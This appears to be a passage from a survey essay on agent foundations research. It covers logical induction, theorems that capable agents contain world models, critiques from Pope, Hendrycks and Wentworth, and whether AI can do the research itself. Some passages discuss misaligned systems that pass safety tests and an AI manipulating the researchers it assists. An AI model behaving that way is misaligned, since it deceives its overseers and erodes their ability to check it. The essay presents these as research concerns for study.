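Another of the 2014 agenda's topics was logical uncertainty, or doubt about facts that more thinking would settle. Standard probability theory does not allow for it, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies this fact about π. A reasoner who followed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without doing any calculation.

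Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. As trading goes on, a slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader is any strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, which roughly means efficiently. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

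To see why this produces sensible beliefs, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for every large n. A trader could sell one share for each n, collect 30 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, making an average of about 20 cents a share for as long as the price stayed there. Prices that nobody can exploit must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

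MIRI's team proved that a computable algorithm meets this criterion, and derived from the criterion many properties that philosophers and logicians had proposed one by one, some as early as 1950. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and they reflect many patterns before anyone has proved the statements involved. The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference.

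The result assumes little about the world, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They write that it uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. Its guarantees either hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take. One of their theorems shows that changing a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor, so it could believe nonsense for its first billion days and still qualify.

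The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, connects the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, which Soares and Fallenstein had used to show a flaw in causal reasoning. In his version, two programs read each other's code before they move, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that the proof exists, so both cooperate. If the proof system proves only true facts about the programs, neither can be tricked into cooperating with a program that defects. Against an unfamiliar program, a proof may not be found in time, but a logical inductor would supply a degree of confidence in the meantime.

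Logical induction is good evidence that a vague question about reasoning can have an exact answer, and that one criterion can explain many separate intuitions. In that respect it resembles Shannon's ideal solution to chess. Programmers could simplify Shannon's ideal into something a machine could run, but the logical induction algorithm came with no similar way to make it practical.

### World models in capable agents

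In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and their colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a system can learn to achieve many different goals without learning how its surroundings work. Their theorem starts from what an agent can do and, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, does not assume that the agent's preferences are rational.

The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and doesn't change over time. The agent doesn't act at random. Each goal it receives is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

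Given all this, an outsider can work out the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. If P is the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, the error of the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0) and an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

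The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. For the first, the agent must begin with a particular action, and then at most k out of N attempts may lead to the state in question. For the second, it must begin with a different action, and more than k of the attempts must lead there. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so its first action shows which goal that is. The outsider varies k to find the point at which the agent switches. This point is close to the typical number of successes in N attempts, so it gives an estimate of P.

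Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. They then trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error.

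Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments that they can't fully observe, for δ below one half. Cifuentes points out that, oddly, an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals are about the true states of the world. Agents also face no penalty for taking a long time, and the result might be false if they did. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reached a similar conclusion for partly hidden environments that reset from time to time.

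Two of the remaining limits matter particularly for safety. The first concerns rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the permitted error is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so a capable agent's behaviour may reveal nothing useful about an unlikely catastrophe. The second is the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, which fails for the disasters that worry alignment researchers because they are irreversible.

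Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract world models from capable systems and use them to check whether plans are safe. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Whoever extracts the model also has to supply the goals, so the theorem does not directly help someone find out whether a trained system has acquired a goal its developers did not intend, which is Wentworth's second kind of failure. Still, of the four results, this one comes closest to what Wentworth wanted from a predictive theory, because it covers any sufficiently competent agent, however its developers built it.

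### What became of MIRI's programme

Outside opinion of MIRI's research was mixed while the programme was running. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the work. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. MIRI later closed the team because it judged progress too slow, not because it doubted the mathematics. Others have continued the work, including Cifuentes at Dovetail Research, with money from ARIA, a British government research funder. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes up an old problem in the same area, how an agent can learn about a world containing other agents as complicated as itself. Levine's article directs mathematicians to a public collection of open problems. The first is to determine how long a proof the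 two cooperating programs might have to search for. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that any computer could find it in a reasonable time.

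## Evidence from trained AI systems

When Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda in 2014, nobody had built anything close to the systems it was about. Developers have since trained neural networks that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks. Many alignment researchers now think they can learn more about alignment from these systems than from idealized agents.

### Copying the process that forms human values

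Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, made this case in 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about alignment research. Pope works on shard theory, which studies how people come to have their values and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. He thinks a human brain learns much as a language model does, in that it gets most of its ability from predicting its next sensory inputs, and a smaller amount of reward steers that ability. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with a little reinforcement learning. They weren't trying to imitate the brain, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that few methods of learning produce powerful minds.

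Pope therefore thinks the best way to give an AI human values is to reproduce the process that forms them in people. He compares the task to copying a painting. A photograph captures what the camera records more accurately, but a painter's copy also has brush texture and the smell of paint, which the photographer may not have known were important. Pope prefers the painter's method because nobody has a full list of what human values contain.

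Filan objected that a good camera is much easier to get than a good painter. Pope replied that this is where the comparison fails, because for AI there is no camera. Deep learning produces working systems, and he knew of no other method that did. The alternative would be "solving agent foundations and then trying to build an AGI, how exactly?" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

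Pope also rejects Wentworth's use of evolution to show how a system can learn the wrong target. Evolution could shape only people's reward circuits and how they learn, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Training, by contrast, adjusts an AI's thinking directly, and the AI will probably have a concept of human values while that happens. On this account, people like ice cream because eating it sets off their reward circuits, and the lesson for developers is not to reward an AI for bad actions. Pope doesn't call that easy, and Wentworth's other failure is that people do reward bad actions because the results look good to them.

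Pope's objection, like the one Rice and Manheim found in Dewey's critique, weakens the case for precise specification more than the case for a theory that would help people understand whatever deep learning produces. Filan asked Pope what he meant by values, a question that such a theory might answer. Pope named the plans that occur to people in the first place and the preferences by which they compare plans. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws out her body, though both would remove her from the building. Filan pointed out that people also think first of whatever is familiar or easy, and asked how to tell values from habits. Pope answered that values are mostly the tendencies that people endorse in themselves and in each other. That is a reasonable start, but a developer who wanted to check whether training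 had reproduced human values would need a more exact definition.

The success of deep learning is also mainly evidence about capability. Pope is right that no rival method gets computers to do as much. Whether the resulting systems will reliably share people's goals is a separate question. Pope's model for training them is human upbringing, which gives very mixed results.

### Systems with too many parts

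Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that a theory could solve alignment. He regards deep learning models as complex systems, like power grids, ant colonies and brains. Many parts interact in such a system, so studying them separately, or even in pairs, will miss much of what the whole does. The organizations that build and run AI are also complex systems.

Hendrycks draws on the history of safety engineering. Analysts once explained an accident as a chain of events with a root cause at the start, but in many industries they now look for several contributing factors, including social ones. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several of those industries, considers safety culture the most important factor to fix. Hendrycks concludes that AI safety is a "wicked problem" rather than a mathematical puzzle. The term comes from social planning and describes problems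 that have no final solution and that people have to keep managing as conditions change.

Hendrycks is probably right that no theorem will make AI safe by itself, but the strong claim is that theory is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Complex systems can also have exact results. The three signals that share information only as a trio are a small case of the interactions Hendrycks describes, and mathematics makes that case clear. Mateusz Bagiński, commenting on Altair's *Agent foundations*, gave an example from biology. Kleiber's law says that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists first noticed this in measurements, and Geoffrey West and others later derived it from the geometry of the networks, such as blood vessels, that carry resources around a body.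 Bagiński thought a theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, or like this kind of science, in which people can prove some things and have to observe or simulate the rest.

Hendrycks's own advice allows for theoretical work. He thinks a field this uncertain should support several lines of research, and he criticizes the safety community for having put too much into reinforcement learning while deep learning was advancing elsewhere. One reader objected that investors diversify because they dislike risk, whereas safety research aims to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. On that view, researchers should spread across topics only if each extra person on a topic adds less than the one before, and in a very small field each may add more. Either argument can justify some work on agent foundations, which is all the weak claim requires, but neither necessarily does. Hendrycks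 adds that some lines of research may not be useful at all.

### Failures that look fine

Wentworth responds to optimism about current systems with the argument he made in *Why Agent Foundations?*, that the failures he fears look fine at first. Such failures make a passed safety test weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose someone thinks a new system has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and that an aligned system always passes its safety tests. If a misaligned system would pass half the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment to about 67 percent. If a misaligned system would pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to about 53 percent. More tests help only if they would catch failures that the earlier ones missed.

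The reply makes good behaviour weaker evidence of safety but not evidence of danger, because a pass is slightly reassuring even in the second case. Visible misbehaviour is harder to interpret because it can fit both views. It shows that training has not made a system reliably good, which fits Wentworth's premises, but each failure that people catch early also fits Shah's expectation that they will notice problems in time to fix them.

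In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth went further and accused most of the field of working on problems because they are easy. He compared these researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He attributes this mainly to selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and has some small results to show. Funders keep paying Bob because seeing results is much easier than measuring whether they help humanity survive.

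Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems and then rationalize it, for example by saying that future AI will solve the hard part. He proposes recruiting people about as skilled as a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

He says that he takes the charge as given and does not try to prove it in the essay. He also grants that the easy problems could, in principle, be the right ones. In a later review under the essay, one reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible focus on what people can solve, and that most work in any field is poor. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought that researchers can also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

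Wentworth's argument about selection also applies to theorists. A theorem about a toy agent is a visible result that may have nothing to do with survival, and Soares and Fallenstein made tractability one of their tests for choosing topics. If Wentworth is right about the incentives, that is no reason to trust one kind of research over another. Choosing between them requires some way to find out whether a line of work addresses the real problem.

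### A demand for predictions

Much of the debate in the comments on Altair's *Agent foundations* was about how anyone could learn about powerful agents. Altair had written that he can't experiment on them because they don't exist yet, and that existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand.

The critic who had complained about selective precedents answered that theories of agency can be tested on people, who are somewhat agentic and generally intelligent, and on AI models, which are cheap to test repeatedly. The critic asked why a theory that applies to neither should be expected to apply to the first powerful AI. Soares himself expects that system to be a mess of ill-fitting parts without a clearly separate goal. The critic also asked in which respects real systems behave like agents, and doubted that anyone could settle this without new data.

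Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists can't test because its distinctive effects appear only at extreme energies. Showell thought agent foundations researchers similarly avoid testing their theories by studying idealized superintelligence. Altair called this a misconception and said he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked for examples of such predictions, but Altair had none yet.

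His two statements are compatible if we read them as describing different stages, where thought produces the theory and existing systems test it later. But that test would be informative only if current models show enough agency, and the essay suggests that they don't.

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem without experiments, but they still learned something by trying their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. This makes a June 2026 argument from a participant in the wider debate seem too strict. The participant claimed that asking for more empirical grounding in agent foundations makes no sense, because either the subject is possible without experiments, or it doesn't exist and its useful parts belong to ordinary empirical research.

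### Learning from random computation

Cole Wyeth, a theorist, answered Showell by citing an experiment, Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), but admitted to not having looked into it yet. The paper concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out in full, but Wyeth thinks language models approximate it when they pick up patterns from the text in their context window.

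The mathematics behind the ideal is short. Let C be a collection of possible sources of data, and let p(c) be the weight given to source c. The mixture

m(x) = Σ p(c) p_c(x)

adds up the probabilities that all the sources assign to a sequence x. It is at least as large as any one of its terms, so if c is the true source, the mixture needs at most log₂(1/p(c)) more bits to encode x than c itself would. For a source with a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is.

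Bloem approximated such a mixture with small neural networks with random weights. Each network turned random characters into a partly predictable sequence, and later networks processed some of those sequences, which added more structure. Bloem then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 20 million of these sequences, without any human writing.

Bloem tested the transformer on predicting the next character in real text and code, and in artificial sequences with simple rules. Guessing at random among the 256 possible characters takes 8 bits per character, and the transformer did better than that on every dataset. Bloem also compared it with a Markov model, which counts what has followed the last few characters in the same passage. The transformer clearly beat the Markov model on Wikipedia articles, a German book and two collections of computer code,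 and larger transformers did better on these datasets. On most of the artificial sequences it did not beat the Markov model. In one of these, each run of six random bits is followed by the same six in reverse, so a perfect predictor would need only half a bit per character, but the transformer failed to learn the pattern. Bloem concedes that a truly universal model would have had no trouble, and that calling the method universal is "a slight overstatement".

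In a further test, Bloem trained one of the transformers on Wikipedia or on the code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same performance as a fresh network, but roughly a million training examples sooner. (That doesn't count the 20 million random sequences, whose cost developers could spread over many later uses.)

This is a fair answer to the complaint that idealized theory never bears on real systems, because the theory suggested a training method that worked on data the network had never seen. But the result supports the theory only loosely. As Bloem notes, other researchers have found that images of fractals help train vision models, so many kinds of structured data may work. The experiment also tests prediction, and the transformer doesn't pursue goals, so the result can't show whether theories of goals or optimization fit trained systems.

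More recent theory suggests why good prediction may not carry over to good action. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied an agent that plans with an imperfect copy of an ideal mixture. Let w be the weight of the true environment in the mixture, and let η be the average number of bits per episode by which the copy does worse than the ideal in training. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's own plans make some situation more common than it was in training. The total squared error of the copy's predictions is then at most

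2 ln 2 × [ log₂(1/w) + κη/w ].

With w = 1/1,024 and η = 0.01, the bound is about 28 if the agent meets situations as often as they came up in training (κ = 1). If some situations become ten times as common, the bound rises to about 156. A perfect training score places no limit on the error in a situation that never came up in training. A planner makes this worse because it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

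The bound is an upper limit, but Suwandi also proved that the extra error does grow this way in infinitely many environments. Nobody has shown that any deployed model meets the theorem's starting condition. Still, the result makes Wentworth's warning more precise. Good behaviour is informative to the extent that testing covers the situations the system will bring about, and an agent that finds new strategies will bring about situations that nobody tested.

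### Can AI do the research?

If AI systems could do agent foundations research themselves, the shortage of time and people would matter much less. Soares and Fallenstein thought it unsafe to delegate the work, because an AI might manipulate the people it was helping, and because people without a theory might ask for the wrong thing.

In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a theorist reported that language models were most useful for finding known facts. They also wrote useful code and sometimes completed proofs that were technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When asked later about newer models, one participant was still testing them and said it was too early to tell.

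That judgment is already out of date for proofs, since AI systems can now prove research-level theorems. They have also begun to contribute to this field. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Richard Ngo mentored, models how a person's present and future selves can work against each other, and AI helped substantially with its mathematics.

The 2014 worry about manipulation now applies much less to a theorem that somebody has already stated exactly. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it or why. If people read the statement carefully and the checker is sound, an AI with bad intentions gains little by being persuasive.

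A proof assistant can't check whether a theorem states the right thing. It would accept Shah's proof that an agent which only twitches is maximizing expected utility, and a proof that the radio signal in Wentworth's example has zero correlation with the signals inside. The mathematics is right in both cases, but the definition misses what people cared about.

People can also check a definition by working through small examples, which is how Neth found the weaknesses of the compactness condition. An AI could search for such examples much faster than a person, but a definition that survives every example so far may still fail on the next one. If people choose among an AI's definitions by how convincing they look, they repeat the first failure in Wentworth's argument, which is selecting for what looks good to them. The other worry from 2014, that people will ask for the wrong thing, therefore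 still applies to definitions.

AI will probably speed up the proofs in agent foundations more than it speeds up the search for concepts. It would help most with topics such as logical uncertainty, where researchers already have an exact criterion and want better algorithms or bounds, and least with human values and goals, where they are still looking for the right thing to define.
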